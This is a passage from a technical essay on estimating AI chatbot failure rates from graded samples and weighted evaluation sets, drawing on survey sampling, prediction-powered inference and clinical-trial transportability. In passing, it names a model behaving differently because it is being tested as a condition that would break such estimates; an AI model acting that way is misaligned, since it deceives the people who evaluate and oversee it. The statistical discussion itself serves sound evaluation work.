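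*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists what the basic method needs. The human-graded replies must come from the same population as the rest. The AI grader must not have learned from the human grades that later correct it. If it has, its errors on those replies will look too small and the confidence interval will be too narrow. The AI grader also needs complete input for every reply, which would exclude conversations whose attachments the log does not keep.

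### Which rate does the interval cover?

Although the formulas agree, the two fields treat different things as random. In survey sampling, the log is fixed and only the draw from it is random, so if the developer repeated the draw many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the failure rate of that week's replies. Prediction-powered inference usually treats the log itself as a random sample from a *superpopulation*, an imagined endless supply of similar replies, and the interval is for the average failure rate in that supply.

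Mozer gives the variance under each view, with $n$ for the number of human grades and $e$ for the difference between human and AI grades:

$$\text{fixed log: } \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{superpopulation: } \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\hat{y}}^2}{N}.$$

Here $S_e^2$ is the variance of the differences in the log, $\sigma_e^2$ is their variance in the superpopulation, and $\sigma_{\hat{y}}^2$ is the variance of the AI grades in the superpopulation. The second formula applies when the human-graded replies and the AI-graded log are independent draws. With 2,000 human grades and a million replies, the two formulas give interval widths within 1% of each other. But if people graded every reply, only the interval for the fixed log would shrink to a point.

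The superpopulation view supports conclusions about next week's requests only if they come from the same distribution as this week's, and random sampling from a log can't ensure that. Anthropic found that people turn more to emotional support and medical questions at weekends, so the assumption can fail within days.

### Many categories, few labels

An overall rate of 0.75% can hide a much higher rate in one category, so developers also want a rate for each category. Dividing 2,000 human grades among 50 categories leaves an average of 40 for each, too few for a precise estimate. Kawano and colleagues address this problem with *small area estimation*, which statisticians developed for national surveys with a handful of respondents in each district.

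The idea is to pull each category's estimate toward a value predicted from all the categories together, and to pull harder where the category's own data are weak. If $z_h$ is the direct estimate for category $h$, $d_h$ its variance and $m_h$ the predicted value, the smoothed estimate is

$$\gamma_h z_h + (1-\gamma_h)\,m_h, \qquad \gamma_h = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_h},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how far the true rates scatter around the predictions. If the direct estimate has a standard error of 4 points and the true rates scatter by 2 points, then $\gamma_h = 4/(4+16) = 0.2$, and the estimate moves 80% of the way to the prediction. Kawano and colleagues use the generalized regression estimate as $z_h$, and their fullest version also lets related categories borrow more from one another.

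They first tested this on a benchmark of 9,324 questions in 34 task types, where they knew whether the language model phi-4 had answered each question correctly. They repeatedly drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and compared the estimates with the true accuracies. They tried three kinds of prediction: the answers of an earlier mathematics model, the answers of a small general-purpose model, and the share of earlier models that got each question right. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

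| Estimator | Mathematics model | General model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz-Thompson | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Generalized regression | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Smoothed, with related categories | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With weak predictions, the untuned method did worse than using no predictions, and tuning fixed this. With the best predictions, smoothing cut the error by 28%. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator would need nearly twice as many labels to match that. Smoothing without predictions barely helped. Each method's 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

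For a test closer to deployment, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 replies from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They treated it as the traffic of a single service with 63 categories, one for each combination of model and conversation type, and sampled 10% of the ratings. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates had a typical error of 2.5 points. Smoothing these estimates with an AI judge's scores and conversation features reduced the error to 1.5 points and roughly halved the average interval width. The judge's scores correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with category averages, so a grader that is unreliable on single replies can still help estimate category averages.

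A developer wouldn't know the true averages, so it would need another way to choose between these estimators. Kawano and colleagues derive a score that estimates each one's error from the sample alone. In their tests on PRISM, the score put the chosen estimator's error at 1.07 times its true value on average, whereas the alternative procedures overstated it by factors of 2.6 to 4.

Satisfaction on a 100-point scale is much easier to estimate than a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies. Smoothing also carries a particular risk for safety work, because it accepts bias in the estimates for individual categories to reduce the average error across them. If one small category has a failure rate of 20% while similar ones have 1%, smoothing will pull its estimate down, though it is the category the developer most needs to notice. More labels weaken the pull, and a good AI grader would raise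 the predicted value for that category, but a developer should still look at the direct estimates alongside the smoothed ones.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even a perfect probability sample supports conclusions only about the population it was drawn from. Kawano and colleagues' first study, for instance, estimates phi-4's accuracy on 9,324 benchmark questions, and drawing those questions at random does not make the benchmark resemble real use.

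To reduce grading, Pinterest also uses a method that goes beyond its design-based guarantee. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) sort posts into ten buckets by model score and use a graded sample of all traffic to estimate, once, the share of each bucket that belongs to a given type of content. For each later product experiment, they average these estimates, weighting each bucket by its share of views. This has the same form as weighting evaluation results by usage, and it is correct only if the share of that content within each bucket stays the same across populations.

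In a test of a content filter, direct sampling showed one type of content falling by 0.70 percentage points, from 3.61% to 2.91% of views, while the reused rates gave a drop of 1.03 points. For a second type, the reused rates gave an estimate of 0.87% of views with the filter on, below the direct estimate's 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Sampling error may explain part of these gaps, and Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so they only illustrate the problem. Xu and colleagues could spot the gaps because they had also graded samples from the experiments.

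For a chatbot, the sampled population consists of one model's replies, under one set of instructions and safeguards, to the people who used it in a certain period. Replacing the model changes the replies and therefore every $y_i$, so last month's grades are no longer the outcomes the developer wants to average. Before release, the new model has no traffic log, and the developer has only its replies to evaluation prompts, which were not drawn from the traffic.

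## Why known usage shares are not sampling weights

Weighting by usage shares looks so much like weighting by inclusion probabilities that people easily credit it with the same guarantee.

### The same arithmetic without the draw

Suppose the traffic is a log of 1,000,000 requests. In the running example, usage weighting makes each of the 200 everyday prompts stand for 900,000 ÷ 200 = 4,500 requests.

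| Category | Requests in the log | Evaluation prompts | Requests per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900,000 | 200 | 4,500 |
| Health | 80,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Emotional distress | 18,000 | 600 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 |

A probability sample could have the same weights. If the developer drew 200 of the 900,000 everyday requests at random, each would have an inclusion probability of 1/4,500 and a design weight of 4,500. With the same number of failures in each category, the estimate would again be 0.74%. But the random sample's weight comes from the probability of selecting each request, while the evaluation's weight is only a ratio of two counts. It would still be 4,500 if the testers had chosen the 200 everyday prompts because the previous model got them wrong.

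Survey statisticians do weight by population shares, a method called *post-stratification*. A pollster whose simple random sample happens to contain too many pensioners can average the results within each age group, then weight those averages by census shares. The pensioners in the sample are still a random sample of pensioners, so their average answer is right in expectation. The same is true of the other age groups, so the weighted estimate is unbiased by design, provided that no group is empty. A developer with hand-picked prompts knows each group's share of usage but has no random sample from which to estimate the results within it.

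*Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) explains that nobody can compute selection probabilities for a sample that was not drawn at random from an explicit list, so the usual weights do not exist. The paper mainly discusses volunteers in online panels. A volunteer belongs to the population and had some unknown chance of joining the panel, whereas a prompt that a tester wrote was never in the traffic and so had no inclusion probability.

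### The bias that remains

Let $e_h$ be the average failure rate in category $h$ over many repetitions of the process that produced the prompts, such as asking the same staff to write new ones. The weighted estimate then has the expected value $\sum_h W_h e_h$, while the rate in traffic is $R = \sum_h W_h q_h$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{bias} = \sum_h W_h\,(e_h - q_h).$$

Both sums use the correct usage shares, so the bias comes entirely from differences between the evaluation rates and the traffic rates within categories.

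Suppose the running example's evaluation rates are the true averages $e_h$, and that real everyday requests fail 0.05% of the time rather than 0.5%. The other three categories match. The bias is then

$$0.90 \times (0.5\% - 0.05\%) = 0.405 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the true rate is about 0.34% and the estimate of 0.74% is more than twice as high. By comparison, the classifier error considered earlier, which more than tripled the measured share of hazardous requests, moved the estimate by only 0.09 points. Even if real hazardous requests never failed at all, the 20% evaluation rate would add only 0.04 points of bias.

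Biases can also have opposite signs. If real conversations with people in distress failed 10% of the time instead of the estimated 5%, that category would contribute −0.09 points and partly offset the everyday error. The total error would be smaller, but the estimate for distress would still be half the true rate.

Such a gap can arise even if the model treats evaluation prompts and real requests in exactly the same way. Say that 95% of real everyday requests are simple and fail 0.02% of the time, and 5% are tricky and fail 0.62% of the time. Together they fail at 0.05%. If 80% of the testers' everyday prompts are tricky, the evaluation rate is

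$$0.2 \times 0.02\% + 0.8 \times 0.62\% = 0.5\%.$$

Splitting the category in two would remove this bias, as long as the developer could recognise tricky requests and knew their share of the traffic.

The weighted estimate from 2,000 prompts has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, which is too large to reveal this bias. If every category had 100 times as many prompts, the interval would run from about 0.65% to 0.83% and exclude the true rate.

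### Two substitutes for a random draw

Without a probability sample, an estimate has to rest on a model. Elliott and Valliant describe two approaches, which make different things random.

*Quasi-randomization* treats the sample as if somebody had drawn it at random with unknown probabilities, then estimates those probabilities. The statistician combines the nonprobability sample with a reference sample that does represent the population, and fits a model that predicts from a unit's recorded features which of the two it came from. If the reference sample is a simple random one, the *pseudo-weight* of a unit with features $x$ is proportional to

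$$\frac{P(\text{reference sample} \mid x)}{P(\text{nonprobability sample} \mid x)}.$$

A chatbot developer could use 10,000 randomly chosen log messages as the reference sample. About 9,000 would be everyday requests, and the evaluation has 200 everyday prompts, so the ratio is 45. The ratios for the other categories are 2, 0.3 and 0.025. All four ratios are the weights in the table above divided by 100, so they produce the same 0.74%. Usage weighting is therefore quasi-randomization with the category as the only feature.

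The method requires that, among units with the same features, selection does not depend on the outcome. Elliott and Valliant note that this is impossible to verify in most applications. For an online panel, they break the probability of inclusion into the chances that a person has internet access, volunteers, receives the survey and answers it, and the first two are hard to estimate. Similarly, an evaluation prompt is included only if someone thinks of the situation, writes it up and decides to keep it. When teams keep the prompts that earlier models failed, as OpenAI did for its challenging sets, the decision to keep a prompt depends directly on an outcome closely related to the one being measured.

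Meng (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, calls the unknown true probabilities "divine" and the ones statisticians assume in their place "device" probabilities. Statisticians cannot estimate the divine probabilities from a nonprobability sample without further assumptions, and it is hard to say what those probabilities would be for prompts written from scratch.

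In *superpopulation modelling*, the statistician models the outcome rather than the selection, fitting a model to the sample and using it to predict the outcome of every unit outside the sample. Post-stratification corresponds to a simple model in which every unit in category $h$ has the same expected outcome $\mu_h$. The estimate of the population mean is then $\sum_h W_h \hat{\mu}_h$, which is the same as usage weighting. A developer who knew the shares of topics and of languages, but not of their combinations, could use *raking*, which also assumes that the effects of topic and language are additive.

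This approach needs a single model that holds both inside and outside the sample, but the sample does not have to be even roughly random. US energy statisticians, for example, deliberately survey the largest units, and the method can work because they choose units by a known size rather than by their answers. For usage weighting, that requirement is *exchangeability within categories*, which means that evaluation prompts and real requests in the same category fail at the same average rate, so every $e_h - q_h$ is zero.

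| Basis of inference | What is random | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The draw | The developer used the stated probabilities |
| Quasi-randomization | An imagined draw | Prompts with the same recorded features had the same chance of selection, whether or not they fail |
| Superpopulation model | The outcomes | Prompts and requests with the same recorded features fail at the same average rate |

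Statisticians can combine the two kinds of model in a *doubly robust* estimator, which is accurate in large samples if either model is correct. This method offers little protection when both models use the same features and those features omit one that matters, such as how tricky a request is.

### How a small correlation spoils a large sample

When a sample does consist of members of the population, its error has an exact formula. Meng (2018) derived it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the sample includes unit $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $f = n/N$ be the fraction of the population in the sample, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome $y$. Across the population, the covariance of $I$ and $y$ equals $f$ times the difference between the sample mean $\bar{y}_n$ and the population mean $\bar{y}_N$. Writing the covariance as a correlation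 $\rho$ times the two standard deviations gives

$$\bar{y}_n - \bar{y}_N = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for every sample, however it was chosen. The *data defect correlation* $\rho$ measures how strongly being in the sample correlates with the outcome. Under random sampling, it differs from zero only by chance.

For example, a safety team reviews 2,000 of a million logged replies, of which 0.75% are failures. With $\rho = 0.005$, the error is

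$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.998}{0.002}} \times 0.086 \approx 0.96 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the team finds a failure rate of 1.7%. A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, but here it means that failing replies were 2.3 times as likely to come up for review as others, which could easily happen if some reviews start from complaints. If that ratio stays the same, reviewing 20,000 replies leaves the error at 0.96 points and narrows the margin around the wrong answer from 0.57 to 0.18 points.

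The identity also gives an *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

For the safety team's 2,000 replies, this is 80. Meng calculated that in the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of similar size made an estimate from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

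Kawano and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the chatbot ratings in PRISM. Participants gave the replies they preferred an average rating of 81.7, and the rejected replies 54.1. The researchers sampled the rejected replies at about twice the rate of the preferred ones, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The resulting bias was typical of an online opt-in survey.

When the sample contained 5% of the replies, the correlation between selection and rating was 0.029 in magnitude. Meng's identity turns this into an error of

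$$0.029 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.95}{0.05}} \approx 0.13 \text{ standard deviations}$$

and an effective sample size of about 63, although the sample held some 3,400 ratings. As Kawano and colleagues added more ratings, the 95% intervals missed the true value more and more often.

Exact traffic shares for the 63 categories would not have helped, because the biased selection happened within categories. It would have helped a great deal to know which replies the participants had chosen, because those choices determined selection. An AI judge was a poor substitute for this information. Its scores for chosen and rejected replies differed by only about 5 points, so prediction-powered inference did not remove the bias either.

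Meng's identity applies only to evaluation prompts that developers take from logs. If testers wrote all the prompts, $I_i$ is zero for every request in the traffic, so the correlation is undefined. The bias formula based on $e_h - q_h$ covers both cases.

### How well weighting has worked in surveys

Opinion researchers have weighted nonprobability samples for decades and can sometimes check the results against a census, official records or an election. This weighting has a mixed record at best. Elliott and Valliant cite a review of 19 studies that put the same questions to a probability sample and an online panel. Only one study found consistently equivalent results from the two, and weighting did not generally reduce the differences by much. An inquiry into the failure of the UK's 2015 election polls blamed unrepresentative samples, which the pollsters' adjustments had not corrected.

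The Pew Research Center tested many weighting methods on large opt-in surveys in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018). Across 24 benchmarks, the average error was 8.4 percentage points without weights, and no method brought it below 6, so even the best method left more than two thirds of the error.

The best-known recent failure is an estimate of Covid-19 vaccination from a survey that recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 US responses a week. According to Bradley and colleagues (2021), the survey contained no more usable information about the national vaccination rate than a simple random sample of 20 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped to run it, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that it was meant to detect trends and compare places, which it could do despite a constant bias.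 Even on 27 March 2021, when the survey ranked the states poorly, ranking them equally well would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people.

In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey estimated changes in the vaccination rate far more accurately than the rate itself. Men made up 84% of respondents, compared with 52% of adults in the census, and weighting lowered the figure only to 66%. The weights did not account for education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. The survey overstated the vaccination rate by a median of 39 percentage points, while a telephone survey with about a tenth as many respondents was off by 16. The Facebook survey's median error for the change in the rate from one period to the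 next was 0.3 points.

The same could be true of AI evaluations. If developers test two models on the same prompts, the difference between the weighted rates may be accurate even when both rates are biased, but only if the biases are equal. A new model whose training targeted the kinds of prompts in the evaluation set would break that condition, because its rate could fall in the evaluation without falling as much in deployment traffic.

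Careful selection can also fail. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters drew adults from census data and matched each to the most similar available panel member. In the raw results, the typical error in a state was 13 points for Donald Trump's vote share and 5 for Kamala Harris's. About 13% of respondents named neither candidate, which explains part of the gap, but Trump's share was still too low in every state even when every unsure respondent was counted for him. The effective sample sizes for Trump's share ranged from 12 to 27 people per state, including 19 in Texas, where 4,222 people responded.

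This tests matching rather than weighting. The survey's published weights bring the results closer to the truth, but the pollsters calculated them after the election using the actual result. Chooi also tried a correction that would have been available before the election, by assuming that the data defect correlation would be the same as in 2016. That cut the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. It worked because the bias had barely changed in eight years, which nobody could have known in advance.

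### Is imperfect weighting better than none?

A developer could accept all this and still reply that 0.74% must be closer to the truth than 9.95%. In the running example that is correct. If $v_h$ is the share of evaluation prompts in category $h$, the bias of the unweighted rate splits into two parts:

$$\sum_h v_h e_h - R = \underbrace{\sum_h (v_h - W_h)\,e_h}_{\text{wrong proportions}} + \underbrace{\sum_h W_h\,(e_h - q_h)}_{\text{wrong rates}}.$$

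Weighting removes the first part of the bias and leaves the second. If the true rate is 0.34%, the first part is 9.21 percentage points and the second is 0.405, so weighting removes 96% of the bias. Weighting would increase the error only if the true rate were above 5.3%, the midpoint between the weighted and unweighted estimates.

Weighting can make an estimate less accurate when the two parts of the error have opposite signs and similar sizes. Suppose an evaluation set contains too many risky prompts, but its prompts are easier than real requests of the same kind. The unweighted rate is 1.2%, the weighted rate 0.4% and the true rate 1.0%. Weighting removed the error from the excess of risky prompts, which had largely offset the error from the easier prompts.

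Evidence from surveys suggests that the result of weighting depends on which variables the weights take into account. Elliott and Valliant describe a study of the 2012 US election that used answers from nearly 350,000 Xbox users, who were mostly white and male. The raw results leaned heavily towards Mitt Romney, but the adjusted results were close to both the election outcome and conventional polls, because the researchers knew each user's party and 2008 vote, which predict voting behaviour very well. The large sample also let them estimate opinion among groups with few Xbox players, such as older minority women.

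Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) simulated less favorable cases in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, using census records for 1.5 million Californians to estimate the share with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. Selection into an opt-in sample of about 74,000 depended largely on income, which the statistician could not see. One of their methods used only the opt-in sample and known population counts by age, race, sex and area, which makes it the closest of their methods to usage weighting. The table compares it with a conventional estimate from a random sample of about 7,300. The conventional estimate had a typical error of 13.5 points, and its intervals contained the truth 91% of the time.

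| Bias before weighting | Typical error per area after weighting | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 86% |
| 6.1 points | 6.1 points | 61% |
| 19.0 points | 18.3 points | 3% |

In the first two cases, the weighted opt-in sample was more accurate than the random one, which had only about 26 people per area. A biased estimate can therefore be more accurate than a very noisy one. A model that used the same random sample more efficiently reduced its typical error to 5.7 points. However, the weighted sample's confidence intervals were too narrow in all three cases, and a statistician with only the opt-in sample could not have known which case applied. Elliott and Valliant advise against using nonprobability samples for critical estimates unless it is reasonably certain that the available features capture how selection worked.

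For a system already in use, usage weighting should be compared with grading a random sample of logged replies, not with the unweighted rate. If the true failure rate is 0.34%, a random sample of about 200 replies has a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, the same as the bias in the running example. Adding evaluation prompts of the same sort would not reduce that bias, so however many were added, the weighted estimate would be no more accurate than one from those 200 replies.

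## How trial results are transported to new populations, and what matches in AI evaluation

An evaluation set that testers wrote resembles a clinical trial more than a survey. Statisticians have worked out what has to be true for a trial's results to hold for other patients, and much of their answer applies to a weighted failure rate.

### Right about participants, wrong about other patients

A *randomized trial* assigns each participant to a treatment by chance. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in their treatment, so comparing their average outcomes gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect on the participants. But participants are not chosen at random. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* describes how investigators set eligibility criteria, invite some of the eligible people, and enrol those who accept. Any of these steps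 can favour people who respond unusually well or badly to the treatment.

Ackerman, Lesko and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Randomized Trial Findings to a Target Population*, give the example of a treatment whose effect is 2 points in people over 40 and 4 points in younger people. In a population with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 3. A trial with 100 older and 50 younger participants would instead find

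$$2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2.67$$

on average, and enrolling more people in the same proportions would only make the 2.67 more precise. Age is an *effect modifier* here, a feature with which the size of the effect varies.

The correction can be small or large. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study compared heart surgery plus medication with medication alone. Of the patients with complete records, 731 agreed to randomization and 955 declined. Among those who agreed, 17.4% of patients assigned to surgery and 20.4% of those assigned to medication alone died within ten years, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. Transporting the result to the patients who declined reduces the difference to between 1.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the method, and all the confidence intervals include zero. The patients who agreed and those who declined had similar recorded characteristics,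 so there was little to correct.

Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*, discuss a study with larger shifts. Its researchers transported the results of ten trials of treatments for substance use disorder to patients in a US database of treatment admissions. In five, the result gained or lost statistical significance. One effect fell from 6.5 to 0.6 on the trial's own outcome measure, and another rose from 3.1 to 13.1. The transported estimates depend on assumptions, so a large shift does not prove that the new figure is closer to the truth.

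Statisticians usually say they *generalize* a result when the trial's participants belong to the target population and *transport* it when they do not, although definitions vary. Applying the result of a trial in some stage 3 breast cancer patients to other stage 3 patients is generalizing, while applying it to stage 2 patients is transporting. Similarly, a developer can generalize an evaluation result to the rest of a log if the prompts came from that log, but has to transport it if testers wrote the prompts.

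### What has to be true

Let $S=1$ for people in the trial and $S=0$ for people in the target population. $X$ stands for the features recorded in both groups, $A$ for the treatment and $Y$ for the outcome. $Y^a$ is the outcome a person would have under treatment $a$, whether or not they receive it. The researcher has outcomes only from the trial but wants to know $E[Y^a \mid S=0]$, the average outcome if everyone in the target population received treatment $a$.

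*Exchangeability* given the measured features means that participants and target patients with the same features would have the same average outcome:

$$E[Y^a \mid X=x, S=1] = E[Y^a \mid X=x, S=0].$$

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, suggest how the choice of features to adjust for can matter. Codeine's risk of side effects might differ between Norway and Japan because the two populations have different variants of a gene that affects how the body processes the drug. If people with the same variant respond alike in both countries, a researcher can adjust for the difference by recording the variant, but not by recording only age and sex.

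For usage weighting, this assumption is exchangeability within categories, and the bias formula given earlier gives the resulting bias when it fails. Trial data alone cannot test the assumption, so statisticians recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the estimate under different violations. In the running example, if real everyday requests failed at anywhere from one-tenth to twice the evaluation rate, the weighted estimate would lie between 0.34% and 1.19%. After release, a developer can also grade a random sample of real replies in each category and compare the failure rates with those from the evaluation, which is often impossible in medicine. This comes too late for the release decision, but it shows how far to trust the same evaluation set next time.

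*Positivity* means that every combination of features found in the target population has some chance of appearing in the trial. Ling and colleagues give the example of a trial restricted to people with a body mass index above 35. Weighting cannot transport the trial's results to people with lower values if body mass index affects the response. An evaluation set without Hindi prompts has the same problem if the traffic contains Hindi requests and the model handles them differently. The developer can add Hindi prompts or state that its estimate excludes Hindi.

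Making $X$ more detailed makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. If $X$ were the full text that the model receives, exchangeability would hold almost automatically, because a model in a fixed configuration has the same chance of failing on a given text whoever wrote it. But positivity would fail, because hardly any real conversation appears word for word in an evaluation set. With only four categories, positivity is easy to satisfy, but exchangeability requires the strong assumption that differences between prompts in the same category don't make the category's failure rate differ between evaluation and deployment.

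Finally, *the treatment and the outcome must mean the same thing in both places*, and taking part in the trial must not change the outcome. Ling and colleagues mention home tests for Covid-19, which people use with supervision in trials but without it afterwards, when false negatives are more likely. In AI evaluation, the treatment is the model together with its instructions and safeguards, so an estimate for the bare model does not transport to a product that adds them. The grading instruction must also stay the same, and the model must not behave differently because it is being tested.

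### From standardization to usage weighting

If these premises hold, and the trial assigned treatments at random, the average outcome in the target population is

$$E[Y^a \mid S=0] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X, S=1, A=a]\,\big|\,S=0\,\big].$$

The inner average is the trial's mean outcome for people with given features. The outer average is taken over those means, using the distribution of features in the target population. Statisticians call this *standardization*.

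They can get the same result by weighting each trial participant with the *inverse odds* of being in the trial:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(S=0 \mid X=x)}{P(S=1 \mid X=x)}.$$

A participant whose features are three times as common in the target data as in the trial data gets a weight of 3. (In a trial with several treatments, the researcher also divides by the chance of receiving the treatment in question.)

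With discrete categories, both methods reduce to post-stratification. Suppose the evaluation set has $n_h$ prompts in category $h$, and a simple random sample of $m$ requests from the log has $m_h$ in that category. The inverse-odds weight is $m_h/n_h$, and the number of failures is $n_h\hat{p}_h$, so the weighted failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_h \frac{m_h}{n_h}\,n_h\,\hat{p}_h = \sum_h \frac{m_h}{m}\,\hat{p}_h = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h.$$

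The last expression is standardization with the category as the only feature. If a sample of 10,000 requests matches the usage shares, the weights are 45, 2, 0.3 and 0.025 and the estimate is 0.74%, the same as with quasi-randomization.

The inverse-odds weights of all the evaluation prompts should add up to the number of sampled requests, 10,000, and they do. If 5% of the traffic belonged to a category with no prompts, the weights would add up to only 9,500, which would show that positivity is violated. An estimate that divides by the sum of the weights would hide this gap, because it implicitly gives the missing requests the average failure rate of the others. However, the check cannot detect bad prompts, because any category with at least one prompt passes, even if that prompt is nothing like a real request.

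Researchers also measure how similar the trial and target populations are before transporting a result. One measure, the Tipton index, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. For categories, the index is $\sum_h \sqrt{v_h W_h}$, where $v_h$ is the share of evaluation prompts in category $h$. The running example scores 0.53. According to the guidelines that Ling and colleagues reproduce, a score between 0.5 and 0.8 means the result can generalize with some bias and larger standard errors, and a lower score means it does not generalize.

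Those thresholds work poorly for AI evaluation. Adding 1,000 hazardous prompts would lower the index to 0.44, even though extra prompts in one category cannot make the weighted estimate worse if they come from the same process as the others. The index measures overlap in the recorded features. A developer who can write as many prompts as it likes should care more about how many it has in each important category.

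### Transporting a model's error rate

Most of this literature concerns treatment effects, but a developer wants to transport the error rate of a model. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) solves a very similar problem for models that predict medical outcomes. Features and outcomes are both known in the source population, but only features are known in the target population. A hospital with no outcome data for its own patients, for example, could not directly measure the model's error on them.

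Steingrimsson and colleagues assume that the outcome has the same distribution in both populations, given the features, and that every combination of features in the target population can occur in the source data. If $g(X)$ is the model's prediction, its mean squared error in the target population is then

$$E\big[\,E[(Y-g(X))^2 \mid X, S=1]\,\big|\,S=0\,\big].$$

This is standardization again, with the squared error in place of the outcome, and inverse-odds weighting gives the same result. The formula requires the two populations to share the same relationship between features and outcomes, but it works even if the prediction model describes that relationship poorly.

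Steingrimsson and colleagues introduce the term *prediction error modifier* for a feature that the model's average error varies with. If a model makes larger errors for older patients, and the hospital's patients are older than those in the source data, the error measured on the source data will be too low for the hospital. AI evaluations usually overstate the error instead, because testers include too many of the prompts on which models fail.

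| Transporting a prediction model's error | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sample from the source population | Evaluation set |
| Target population | Deployment traffic |
| Recorded features of a patient | Category of a prompt |
| Prediction model | AI model with its instructions and safeguards |
| Squared prediction error | Graded failure, 0 or 1 |
| Prediction error modifier | Any feature of a request that predicts failure |
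| Same outcome distribution given the features | Exchangeability within categories |
| Positivity | Every kind of request in the traffic can occur in the evaluation set |

The match is weakest in the top row. Steingrimsson and colleagues assume a simple random sample from the source population, but hand-written prompts are not a random sample from any population anyone could list. The usual confidence intervals therefore require one more assumption for an AI evaluation than for a medical model.

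The AI problem is also easier because a graded failure is already the quantity the developer wants to average. Equal failure rates within categories in evaluation and deployment are therefore sufficient. Transporting a squared error requires more than equal average outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 10 for patients of a certain kind, whose outcomes are 9 or 11 equally often in the source population and 5 or 15 equally often in the target. The average outcome is 10 in both populations, but the mean squared error is 1 in the source and 25 in the target.

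Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, apply the same reasoning to AI benchmarks. In their example, 60% of a benchmark's questions are about algebra, 20% about geometry and 20% about combinatorics, while users ask about the three topics equally often. Each algebra question therefore gets a weight of 5/9 and each of the others 5/3. If a model answers 90% of the algebra questions correctly and 60% of the rest, weighting lowers its score from 78% to 70%. Truong and Koyejo call this kind of mismatch between benchmark and user questions *covariate shift*. They distinguish it from *concept drift*, in which the model's chance of success on a given kind of question changes, for example because the developer has updated the model or its instructions. Weighting cannot correct concept drift. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes transportability's formal results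 as stronger than those of neighbouring frameworks but narrower in scope.

Weighting may correct only a small part of the gap between benchmark and deployment performance. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomized trial in which people consulted chatbots about medical conditions. The models identified conditions with 95% accuracy in the benchmark but only 34% when real users took part. Replacing questions written by doctors with questions written by patients accounted for 12 of the 61 percentage points. The rest arose from conversations with several turns and from what users did with the answers. The split depends on the order in which the conditions are changed, but reweighting the doctors' questions could have closed at most the 12-point part of the gap, and only if some of them resembled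 what patients write.

### Two models can answer the same prompt

Trials need randomization because researchers see each participant's outcome under only one treatment. They can't observe, for example, how a patient who had surgery would have fared without it. An AI developer can give the same prompt to two models, each starting fresh, and observe both outcomes. Both models then face identical prompts, so the developer doesn't need to randomize.

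This advantage disappears if the developer compares models using ordinary logs. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that sending harder requests to a larger model can make that model look worse. Suppose the large model fails on 0.5% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones, and the small model fails twice as often on both. The system receives 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard requests. It sends 100 of the easy ones and 900 of the hard ones to the large model, and the rest to the small one. In the logs, the large model's failure rate is 4.55% and the small model's is 1.9%.

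Giving both models the same prompts also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts. One fails on 100 and the other on 80, including 70 prompts that both fail. Their failure rates differ by 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. If each model had answered its own random set of 1,000 prompts, the margin would have been about 2.5 points, and each model would have needed about four times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

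Both results apply to the prompts in the evaluation. To conclude that one model is also better in deployment, the developer has to transport the difference.

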